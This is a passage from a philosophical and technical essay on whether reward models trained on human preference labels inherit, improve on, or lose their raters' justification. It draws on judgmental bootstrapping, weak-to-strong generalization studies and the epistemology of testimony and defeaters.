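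Deleting the question changed the reward model's scores less than any other change tested, even though nobody can tell whether a solution is correct without knowing the problem. In one test, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked the best. Average accuracy on four sets of problems was 64.4% without selection, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% when the reward model selected without seeing the question. The reward model therefore kept about four fifths of the gain without the question. Accuracy was lower, at 65.4%, when it saw the question from a different problem.

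The pattern was clearer with a weaker language model and eight solutions per problem. Selection raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Accuracy still reached 32.2% without the question, but fell to 24.0% with the wrong question, slightly worse than with no selection.

Xu and colleagues may go too far in concluding that these models assess whether a solution is coherent, and not whether it answers the question. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers from the problem, so a competent mathematician could often reconstruct the question from the solution and check the work. The models also use the question when they have one, as shown by the lower scores they give when the question is wrong. A more cautious conclusion is that the scores depend on how well the parts of the text fit together. A wrong question would then lower the score because it conflicts with the solution, while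 a missing question creates no conflict.

Coherence is a reasonable basis for judging mathematics, where mistakes often produce contradictions. It would be a worse basis for judging answers to the question about summer. Answer A is coherent, since a planet would be warmer if it were closer to its star, but it is wrong because the Earth isn't closer to the Sun in the European summer. Xu and colleagues didn't test questions like this, and reward models trained on raters' preferences may behave differently. But their results suggest that even a model trained on labels based on correctness can learn to judge answers by something that only correlates with correctness.

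### What the base model brings

A reward model's basis can also include things it didn't get from labels. Earlier work found that one reward model favoured the word "love" as the greatest thing ever, while another from the same developer favoured "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated whether such differences between reward models come from the language models they were built on.

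Ten leading open reward models scored single words as replies to 54 versions of a question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. Psychologists had previously classified some of these words as concerning agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". When the question was about the greatest thing, models built on Meta's Llama tended to rank agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models tended to rank communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

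The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward modelling. To show this, the researchers treated the difference between them as if it were a reward. Suppose Gemma gives a word the probability p as a reply and Llama gives it q. They scored the word by

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is than Gemma to produce the word. Multiplying by the average probability gives little weight to words that neither model is likely to use. A word with a probability of 0.4 from Llama and 0.1 from Gemma scores 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. A word with probabilities of a millionth and a billionth scores almost nothing, even though the ratio is far larger. Among the more than 85,000 vocabulary items the two models share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love"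 in all 21 comparisons between different sizes of the two models.

The controlled experiments matter most for the question of transmission. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma were trained with the same labels and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed the same. On another dataset, training on roughly 100,000 preferences removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after that many. A gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method may have helped preserve it.

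Two developers with the same labels can therefore end up with different verdicts if they start from different language models. The difference can't be due to anything the raters thought, because the raters were the same. However, Christian and colleagues tested one-word replies to questions of value, which have no correct answer, so the base model couldn't make the scores more or less accurate. Their results show that pretraining affects the basis of a verdict, but not whether pretraining ever improves it.

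### Tracing one verdict to its sources

A reward model's scores depend on cues its raters used, shortcuts that happened to match their choices, and tendencies the base model already had. A developer could change one thing at a time to find out how much each contributes to a particular score.

Suppose her reward model scores answer A about summer 1.1 higher than B. She could collect new labels for the same pairs from raters who look up the facts, and retrain the model. If the gap shrinks, the original raters' cues caused part of it. She could instead keep her raters and add conflict pairs that they judge correctly, so that polish no longer predicts their choices. If that shrinks the gap, the model had been using a shortcut. Or she could keep all the labels and start from a different language model, to test whether the base model contributed. The three changes in the gap need not add up to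 1.1, since the sources interact. For example, a base model that picks up tone more readily than astronomy will make tone an easier shortcut to learn.

What the raters can pass on depends on the basis of the model's verdict. If the verdict depends on a cue the raters used, the model has taken over one of their reasons, even if that reason was a bad one, such as A's confident tone. If it depends on a shortcut, the raters can have passed on at most evidence that polished answers are usually correct, which doesn't help with a conflict pair like this one. If it depends on the base model and would have been the same with any other raters, whatever support it has doesn't come from these raters.

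## Can a reward model's verdicts be better based than its raters'?

A reward model could do better than its raters if part of the support for its verdicts comes from another source. Its verdicts could be correct more often or have better grounds, and either is possible without the other.

Suppose a rater checks the facts in every pair but clicks on the wrong answer 12% of the time, so 88% of her labels are correct. As in the earlier example of careful raters, the correct answer is also the more polished one in 90% of the pairs, and a reward model trained on her labels learns to judge by polish alone. The model is right 90% of the time, so it is more accurate than her labels, but her judgments are better based because she checked the facts.

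A reliabilist may accept that the model's verdicts have slightly more warrant, because the model's method is right slightly more often on these pairs. But she could avoid this conclusion by saying that the process to assess is the rater's checking, which is nearly perfect, and that the bad clicks are only errors in recording its results. Or she could assess both the model and the rater over a wider range of pairs, since the model would do much worse than the rater if conflict pairs were more common.

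An evidentialist can reach the same conclusion without looking at other pairs. Polish is poor evidence compared with what the rater looked up, even when it happens to favour the right answer. A reward model may have no evidence of its own, but a developer who relies on this one has only as much evidence as polish provides. So a test on questions with known answers could show that a reward model is more accurate than its raters without showing that its verdicts are better based, because that depends on where the improvement came from.

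### A steadier version of the same judge

Decades before reward models existed, psychologists were replacing judges with models of those judges, a method they called judgmental bootstrapping. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used judgments that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scales, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Yet for 86% of the psychologists, the regression's predictions correlated more strongly with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did.

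The improvement was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. In a stricter test, Goldberg built the regressions from a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The regressions were still more accurate 72% of the time.

His explanation is that a clinician "has his days" and, when tired or distracted, may rate the same profile differently than he did the week before. A regression always applies the same weights, so it keeps the clinician's usual policy and drops the random departures from it.

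The lens model equation makes this precise. It comes from research inspired by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who held that people judge what they can't observe through cues they can. One regression predicts the outcome from the cues and another predicts the judgments from the same cues. The judge's accuracy, r_a, is the correlation between judgments and outcomes:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

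R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments, and researchers treat it as the judge's consistency. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the cues correctly. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. A positive C suggests that the judge has some skill that a weighted sum of these cues misses.

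Replacing the judge with the regression makes R_s equal to 1 and removes the last term, which leaves G × R_e. Suppose G is 0.8, R_e is 0.7, R_s is 0.8 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45, and her model's is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. With the right weights, the same cues would give 0.70. Modelling the judge therefore removes her inconsistency but not the errors in her weights.

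A judge with enough unmodelled skill can still beat her model. In this example, C would have to exceed about 0.26. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found an average C of 0.17 in studies of experts and 0.03 in studies of novices. A C of 0.17 would raise the accuracy of the judge in the example to 0.52 and close most of the gap between her and her model.

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks (249 in the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008). The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of their models was 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and smaller when the judges had expertise. Karelaia and Hogarth say the only real test of such models is how they perform on new cases, and these estimates don't come from that test. *A Critical Meta-Analysis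 of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier analyses of this kind did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much the model's accuracy depends on the judge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights are better than real judges, as long as each cue is coded so that it consistently points one way. Seven years later, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discussed giving every cue the same weight, for example to choose a bullet for the Denver police. If random or equal weights work this well, the model's accuracy may not come from the judge's own weights. She may contribute little more than knowing which cues matter and which way they point, and in Goldberg's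 study the questionnaire had already supplied the cues.

A model of a judge can be better based than many of her individual ratings, though not better than her ratings when she is at her best. On a bad day, she may have good grounds for a rating but not base it on them, and then she has propositional but not doxastic justification. The model's predictions always depend on the cues in the way that her ratings usually do. But Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges "have common misconceptions" about some piece of information and weight it improperly, the model will too. A rater who overvalues confidence will sometimes get distracted and pick the hedged answer about summer, which is the better one, but a perfect model of her policy would never pick it.

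Goldberg's regressions could use only the 11 scales the psychologists saw, whereas a reward model can use anything in the text. It can therefore pick up some of the skill that a linear model would miss, but it can also replace the rater's cue with an easier one. The careless rater at the start of this section checked facts, but the model trained on her labels went by polish, so although it is more consistent than she is, it isn't applying her policy.

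### Pooling raters who share a cue

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. This composite had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist (0.28) or the typical model (0.31), although the best individual psychologist reached 0.39. A regression fitted to the composite scored only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so modelling had little left to improve. Averaging can also cancel errors peculiar to one judge, even if she makes them consistently.

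Its benefit depends on how the judges' errors are related. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Now suppose the raters all give weight to a confident tone. In 20% of pairs the more confident answer is wrong, and each rater is right on only 30% of these conflict pairs but on 80% of the rest. Within each kind of pair, their errors are still independent.

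| Pairs | One rater is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict pairs (20%) | 30% | 16.3% |
| Other pairs (80%) | 80% | 94.2% |
| All pairs | 70% | 78.6% |

Each rater is still right 70% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7). Pooling their judgments still raises accuracy overall, but lowers it on the conflict pairs. With very many raters, the majority would be wrong on nearly all the conflict pairs and right on nearly all the others, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. If the raters' errors were fully independent, overall accuracy would approach 100%.

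Unanimous votes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If raters' errors were independent, a unanimous vote of five would be right 98.6% of the time. When they share the cue, it is right 88.6% of the time. In that case, more than 99% of the unanimous mistakes are on conflict pairs.

A developer couldn't find the problem by checking how often raters agree. Two raters with independent errors would agree on 58% of pairs, but two who share the cue would agree on 66%, so the shared error makes the labels look better. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result about combining several imperfect supervisors. The supervisors' disagreements show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. If the truth were different and every supervisor's error shifted by the same amount to compensate, their predictions would be unchanged, so finding the shared error requires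 some correct answers from another source.

Reward models are rarely trained on five labels for the same pair. They pool labels across pairs by giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears. Suppose one answer in each of a thousand pairs contains an arithmetic error, and each pair has one label, from a rater who picks the correct answer 70% of the time. The answers without errors will win about 70% of the comparisons. A model that can detect the errors will therefore learn to score the correct answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in every pair, so it will rank every pair correctly.

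The same pooling can strengthen a shared cue. Take a reward model that recognises both correctness and polish, and scores an answer by adding a weight c if it is the correct one and a weight p if it is the more polished one. Suppose it trains on labels like those in the table, with confident answers counting as the more polished ones. On ordinary pairs, the correct answer leads by c + p, and raters choose it 80% of the time. On conflict pairs, it leads by c − p, and they choose it 30% of the time. The best fit therefore satisfies

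c + p = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

c − p = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

which gives c ≈ 0.27 and p ≈ 1.12. This model is right about every ordinary pair and wrong about every conflict pair, so its accuracy is 80%. That is better than a single rater and slightly better than the majority of five, but polish has four times the weight of correctness in its scores. (The weight on correctness is still positive, so a developer who knew about the raters' bias might be able to make use of it.)

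For an evidentialist, pooling raters' judgments can improve the grounds for a verdict as well as its accuracy, but only if the raters contribute different grounds. For example, one rater might reject an answer because of what she knows about the Earth's tilt, and another because of what he knows about January.

Pooling labels across pairs also requires something that connects the pairs. A label on a pair about the seasons has no obvious bearing on a pair about the boiling point of ethanol, unless the model can detect a shared feature such as agreement with textbooks. A few thousand binary choices could hardly teach it chemistry and astronomy, so if it can detect such a feature, it learned most of that ability in pretraining.

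### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The underlying language model may contain knowledge that the raters lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether imperfect labels can bring such knowledge out, using a small language model in place of human raters. They trained this model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

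PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 50%.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the labels.

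The results for reward modelling were much weaker. The task was to predict which of two responses people had preferred, in the private data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would mean an accuracy of 62%. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling. The best method for reward modelling was to train the models further without labels, to improve their internal representations, before training them on the task.

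The "correct" labels in this task were people's choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would predict people's preferences as well as the larger model can. If the student corrected a mistake that most people make, the correction would count as an error. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a reward model can avoid its raters' shared errors. It does suggest that accurate predictions of people's preferences are harder to elicit with poor labels than correct answers to ordinary language tasks.

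Newer experiments with reward models are more encouraging but uneven. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used models with one to two billion parameters to supervise models with eight billion, on six datasets of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. Among Meta's Llama models, the larger ones outperformed their supervisors on all six datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger ones did so on three and fell short on the other three, by up to 3.1 points. The larger Llama models recovered 32% to 146% of the gap, which seems far better than 10%, but the gaps were only about two to five points wide.

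Le and colleagues also tested the students on datasets from which neither student nor supervisor had been given any examples. They stress how unstable the results were. With Llama, for example, the student's lead over its supervisor ranged from zero to 5.8 points. But their figures show the student ahead in 22 of 24 such comparisons, level in one and negligibly behind in the other. The students did much worse on these datasets than models trained for them, but Le and colleagues attribute only about one point of the six-point shortfall to the weak labels. Most of the rest would have occurred with the original human labels too.

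Their remedy was a penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the dataset with the raters' explanations, the penalty raised the lead over its supervisor from 1.7 to 3.6 points. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the lead rose from 1.5 to 8.2. These gains suggest that the students' advantage may come from useful distinctions learned in pretraining, some of which training on weak labels removes. However, with the same penalty, a Qwen student was still 2.6 points behind its supervisor on the Anthropic data.

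*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments on images, text and preferences, a shift in the data often left the student less accurate than its supervisors. So students can improve on their supervisors when the data change, but developers can't rely on it.

### Which errors the student copies

In some of their tests, Burns and colleagues created artificial errors by flipping some of the correct labels. They always matched the error rate of a real supervisor but varied which labels they flipped. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student soon began to reproduce the errors.

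In another test, they made the supervisor's answer trivially easy to copy by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated it, such as "I think this is incorrect." Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term, they recovered less than 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

Two theoretical papers explain this pattern for simple cases. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, in a regression setting, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the "misfit", which is how far the trained student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

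Failing to learn helps only if what the student misses is error. Li and Cai give a more general formula for one type of linear student, with errors measured as mean squares:

student's gain = (supervisor's error that the student can't represent) − (truth that the student can't represent)

The student copies every supervisor error that it can represent. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from the first group and 6 after the second. The results differ only because the student can represent the largest part of the second group's error. The theorem covers linear students, and a fully retrained language model is not linear. But the theorem fits the experiments with flipped labels, where students filtered out random mistakes and copied mistakes that depended on length.

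By this reasoning, a reward model should filter out its raters' misclicks, because they leave no trace in the text of an answer. It should also learn the raters' preference for polish, because it can detect length, formatting and a confident tone in the text.

A counterargument is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. If that trend held for human raters, better base models would make better reward models from the same labels, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not. A language model has little reason to have learned what errors a much smaller model makes, but its pretraining data are full of human errors. It may therefore represent "what people would find convincing" at least as clearly as "what is true". If raters often mistake the first for the second, their labels will do little to teach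 the reward model to favour what is true over what is convincing.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study misleading cues directly. In their example, a model must tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals against the unusual background form a minority, like conflict pairs among pairs of answers. The supervisor learns from correctly labelled data, then labels a second set for the student, in which the share of minority cases may differ. In their theoretical model, the student always outperforms its supervisor if the two shares are equal and the second set is large enough. If the shares differ, the student may do no better than its supervisor however much data it has, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments on image datasets supported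 the theory.

This has an awkward consequence for a developer who wants to break her reward model's dependence on polish. She might add many more conflict pairs than raters normally meet. If the raters can judge these pairs correctly, that should help. But if they learned to trust confident prose where it was usually reliable, they will mislabel many of the added pairs, and in the theory of Liu and colleagues a large mismatch of this kind is just what can stop a student from improving on its supervisor. (Human raters may of course adapt better than the supervisors in that model.)

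A student's success also doesn't prove that its pretraining supplied knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations that others have proposed. The student may have greater capacity than its supervisor, its training may include stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions), or training may stop before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. The last two could make the student more accurate just by smoothing out erratic labels, much as Goldberg's regressions did. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that regularisation can have this effect in simple models. They also describe a mixed case where the student learns easy features from its supervisor and relies on its pretraining for hard features that the supervisor can't capture.

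### Transmitted, generated or already there

When a reward model surpasses its raters through consistency or pooling, much of the additional warrant comes from the raters themselves. Suppose a rater who usually checks arithmetic was tired and picked an answer with an arithmetic error. Her judgment on that pair had no warrant, but the model's verdict can have some, based on the many pairs on which she and others did check. This warrant looks newly generated if we consider only that pair, but it comes from the raters' warrant on other pairs in the dataset.

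A reward model can draw on knowledge from pretraining that its raters lack. Suppose raters carefully check facts in thousands of pairs of answers about history and chemistry but never see a pair about astronomy. A reward model trained on their labels then scores a correct explanation of summer above an incorrect one, because the labels made its scores depend on accuracy and its base model had learned astronomy from text. The raters may know nothing about the Earth's tilt, and if so, they had no warrant for that explanation to transmit.

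The raters contributed a standard for judging answers, and the base model supplied the facts to which the standard applies. Had the same base model been trained on the choices of people who admire confidence, it might well have preferred the wrong answer. The labels don't have to be very reliable to convey this standard. As in the example of the arithmetical slips, they can be wrong 30% of the time if the errors have no pattern.

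*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the test with weaker supervisors on 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models, and tried to measure the two contributions separately. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, and training on their labels raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The researchers then compared each trained student with a copy trained on correct labels instead. Where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge the student already had. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

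These attributions are a little too simple. Burns and colleagues, who first used these tasks, gave each question two possible answers, so a student could be right about half the time by guessing. A better comparison for the 42.2% would be how often a second copy, also trained on correct labels, correctly answers the questions the first got wrong. Smoothing could also account for part of the 71.9%. But another finding from the same paper supports the general idea. Students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy, which makes sense if each has something the other lacks. This finding is less encouraging for human raters and base models that have learned the same misconceptions from the same sources.

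A reward model's warrant about summer may have been transmitted from the people whose writing went into the base model, even though its raters had none to give. That writing includes the work of astronomers and of people who learned from them. The warrant is new relative to the raters, but it would be misleading to say that the reward model generated it. Faulkner similarly traced the pupils' knowledge in the case of the creationist teacher past Stella to the biologists. Burns and colleagues count their student models' earlier training on a great deal of human writing as a limitation of their experiments.

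The warrant was also not entirely present before training on the raters' labels. The base model had learned the relevant facts, but it produced no scores that depended on them. It was roughly like the rater who could have explained axial tilt if asked but picked the longer answer. Training on labels can change what the scores depend on, and in that respect it can turn something like propositional justification into something like doxastic justification. It can also do the opposite. When Wang and colleagues trained models on verdicts alone, the reasons the models gave became less like those of careful raters.

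A developer can test whether a reward model has better grounds than its raters by varying the tone of answers on a subject the raters get wrong. If the raters judge explanations in astronomy by tone, but the model prefers the correct one in many pairs regardless of which sounds more confident, it can't have learned its verdicts about astronomy by imitating the raters.

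## When do reasons to doubt the raters become reasons to doubt the model?

Developers have good reason to suspect that raters sometimes mistake confidence for accuracy. This is a defeater for someone who would otherwise trust the labels, but it isn't obvious whose judgments it defeats. The raters may never have heard of the problem, the reward model has no beliefs about its raters, and the user of the finished policy has probably never thought about the raters.

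### A defeater the hearer doesn't have

In Lackey's case of the Persistent Believer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, an eye doctor named Eyal tells Persia that the drops she has just had will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no effect. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot and later tells her friend Fred about it. Eyal's warning gives her an undercutting defeater, so she isn't justified in believing that there was a badger. Fred has good reasons to trust her and knows nothing about the drops. Lackey argues that Fred comes to know there was a badger even though Persia doesn't.

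If Lackey is right, the necessity claim fails even when the speaker believes what she says. The case is also awkward for the inheritance view, because evidence that doesn't justify Persia's belief could hardly justify Fred's. *In Defence of Transmission* (2015) replies that justification transmits only if the listener presumes that the speaker has justification for what she says. If Fred doesn't presume this, his belief isn't a case of transmission, so it can't be a counterexample. If he does, a defender of transmission can argue that his belief isn't justified.

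A rater could be in Persia's position. Suppose the rater who knows about axial tilt gets a message from her employer saying that she failed a test on judging science answers, but the employer has confused her with someone else. She ignores the message and picks B for her usual good reasons. The message defeats her warrant for that judgment, but the developer hasn't seen it. Her label is as good a guide to the better answer as it would have been without the message, and a reward model trained on it will give the same scores.

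Fred was lucky, though, that Eyal was wrong. If the drops had blurred Persia's vision, Fred would have been relying on blurred vision even if nobody had told either of them. The evidence that raters favour polish seems accurate, unlike Eyal's warning. A rater's defeater may not transfer to the model, but her unreliability affects her labels even if nobody knows about it.

A reason to doubt the raters is a reason to doubt the model's verdict only if the verdict depends on whatever was wrong with their judgments. It doesn't always, because the model can average out careless clicks and may encode some astronomy that the raters don't know. But if the raters rely on polish when they judge answers, the model's verdict can easily depend on polish too.

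### Who has the defeater?

Lackey distinguishes two kinds of defeater, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychological and normative. A psychological defeater is a doubt or belief that the hearer has, and a normative defeater is one that she ought to have, given her evidence. Graham and Lyons discuss an example of Lackey's in *The Structure of Defeat*. A reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her vision is almost completely unreliable. Without good reason, she refuses to believe him, so she has no doubts about her vision, but she ought to have them.

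A developer who has read the research on raters and accepts it has a psychological defeater for her trust in the labels. If she reads it but dismisses it because the labels were expensive, she is like Alice. She can't claim to be in Fred's position in either case, because Fred was justified only as long as he hadn't heard about the drops. Even the most permissive theories of testimony don't help her. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us without positive reason to think them reliable, but only if we have no undefeated defeater.

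She could object that the research concerned other people's raters. Hosking and colleagues paid people to check answers in a few minutes, whereas she may have hired astronomers and given them an hour. If she has evidence that her raters check facts, that evidence can defeat this reason for doubt. But if she knows only that her raters are different people, she has little reason to think they are better.

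The position of a developer who has never come across the research is more controversial. Some philosophers use "normative defeater" for evidence that a person doesn't have but should have had, such as a letter under her doormat that she ought to have checked for. *Against normative defeat* (2021) argues that there are no normative defeaters, although many epistemologists report the intuition that there are. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019) includes a related case from Gilbert Harman, in which a newspaper correctly reports an assassination and the victim's associates deny it on television. Jill reads the report but, unlike everyone else, hasn't heard the denials. Harman thinks the denials still prevent her from knowing about the assassination, but William Lycan disagrees.

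In Harman's case, the evidence Jill lacks is misleading, so the view that missing it does her no harm has some appeal. But a developer who missed the research on raters lacks accurate evidence about her own data. Even if her ignorance preserves her justification, it doesn't make her reward model any better.

Graham and Lyons reject both of Lackey's categories. They object in particular to her claim that a doubt can defeat a belief even if the doubt is itself unjustified. Suppose someone has strong evidence for a belief, and a brain tumour then causes her to believe something incompatible with it. Lackey's account implies that the original belief is no longer justified, which they find implausible. If they are right, a developer who has only a groundless hunch that her raters are lazy doesn't have a defeater. But the developer who dismisses research she has read can still have one, because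 on the account they credit to John Pollock, who gave defeat its classic treatment, evidence can defeat a belief just because the person has it, whether or not she draws the right conclusion from it.

If we treat the reward model as an instrument, it has no doubts, so only the people who rely on its verdicts can have defeaters for them. The user of the policy is in a position more like Fred's. She may know nothing about raters, although some non-reductionists would require her to watch for signs of trouble.

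### A procedure that believes every label

Lackey's case of the Compulsively Trusting concerns a flaw in the hearer. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truthfully and with excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn would have believed this even given massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Kevin knows he is moving but Quinn doesn't, and that the sufficiency claim is therefore false. Graham and Bachman suggest that defenders of the claim needn't be troubled, because they generally accept that a hearer's irrationality can block the transfer of knowledge.

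Ordinary reward-model training resembles Quinn. It raises the score of the chosen answer, whatever the two answers contain. If a software error reversed every label in the file, training would run just as well and produce a model that scored the worse answers higher. The 2017 work on behaviour clips allowed for a fixed rate of random mistakes, which slightly reduces how much training relies on the labels but discounts them all alike.

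A developer could make training more discriminating by discarding labels that disagree with the majority. Consider the earlier example of raters who share a taste for confidence, each right about 80% of the time on ordinary pairs and 30% on conflict pairs. If five of them label each pair and the developer drops the minority's labels, 88% of the labels she drops from ordinary pairs will be wrong, but 77% of those she drops from conflict pairs will be right. Disagreement with the majority isn't a very useful sign of error when most raters make the same mistake.

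She could instead weight raters by their record on questions with known answers. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. Five raters who are each right 60% of the time get 0.41 apiece, or 2.03 together, so the one good rater outvotes them. A rater who is right only 30% of the time on some subject gets a weight of −0.85, so her vote counts in favour of the answer she rejected. The weights would have to be specific to the subject, because a rater with a good overall record can still be bad at astronomy.

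Another approach, such as Burns and colleagues' confidence term, lets the model's existing knowledge override a label, somewhat as a hearer can disbelieve testimony. This helps when the base model is more accurate than the raters, but if the base model shares a misconception with them, it will become more confident in that misconception.

Training may not need to distinguish good judgments from bad ones if another part of the process does. Graham and Bachman describe a case of Goldberg's in which Frank pours away any leftover milk each morning and puts the empty carton back in the fridge. His guest Mary, who doesn't know this, sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk. There happens to be some, because Frank forgot that he had bought it. Mary doesn't know that there is milk, but Goldberg thinks Sonny comes to know it, because Frank is in the kitchen and would have spoken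 up if the carton had been empty.

A developer who removes bad labels before training could play Frank's role, and the reward model could then safely learn from the labels that remain. But Frank can correct Mary because he knows what is in the carton. A developer who doesn't know which answers are correct can remove labels that arrive suspiciously fast, for example, but she can't tell when a rater who seems careful is wrong.

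### Which verdicts lose their support

A textbook that contradicts answer A gives the developer a rebutting defeater for the model's verdict in A's favour. It gives her little reason to doubt the model's verdict on another question, such as the boiling point of ethanol, since even a good model makes occasional mistakes. But if she checks 50 verdicts and finds 20 errors, she has an undercutting defeater for the verdicts she hasn't checked, because the errors show that the model's method is poor.

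Knowing that the raters go by polish gives the developer an undercutting defeater from the start, and it can be partial. Pollock's classic definition was all or nothing, but Graham and Lyons reformulate it so that a defeater can weaken justification without destroying it. This one weakens verdicts most on conflict pairs. The developer can't identify these pairs without knowing which answers are correct, but she can usually see which answer is more polished, and therefore which verdicts polish might explain.

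Suppose that one in five of the pairs the same raters judge is a conflict pair. Before she sees any label, the developer can bet on the more polished answer and be right 80% of the time. When a rater picks that answer, the probability that it is correct rises only to 82%. (If the rater were right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair, it would rise to 90%.) When the rater picks the plainer answer, the probability that the plainer answer is correct rises from 20% to 27%. Both labels are weak evidence, but the label for the plainer answer multiplies the odds in that answer's favour by 1.5, and the label for the polished answer by only 1.14, because a taste for polish explains only the choice of the polished answer.

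In the earlier example, the reward model fitted to these raters' judgments always preferred the more polished answer. That answer is correct 80% of the time, so a developer who can already see which answer is more polished learns nothing more from the model about which one is correct.

The research on polish gives the developer little reason to doubt a verdict for the plainer of two answers, since the model must have responded to something other than polish. It also gives her little reason to doubt a verdict on two equally polished answers, though she may have other reasons to doubt both kinds of verdict.

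### Why a high score on held-out labels doesn't answer the doubt

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of its training, so the score measures how often the model agrees with the raters. If a model agrees with them on 90% of held-out pairs, its developer might naturally conclude that it picks the better answer about 90% of the time. The raters would then have to be fairly good too. If the model is wrong on 10% of pairs and disagrees with the labels on 10%, at least 80% of the labels must be correct. She might therefore think the score answers her doubts about the raters.

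Crispin Wright's work on failures of transmission helps to explain what has gone wrong here. In one of his examples, you know that Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks like Jessica, believe that she is Jessica, and infer that she isn't Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but it can't give you a reason to believe its conclusion, because the girl's appearance supports the belief that she is Jessica only if you already have an independent reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn.

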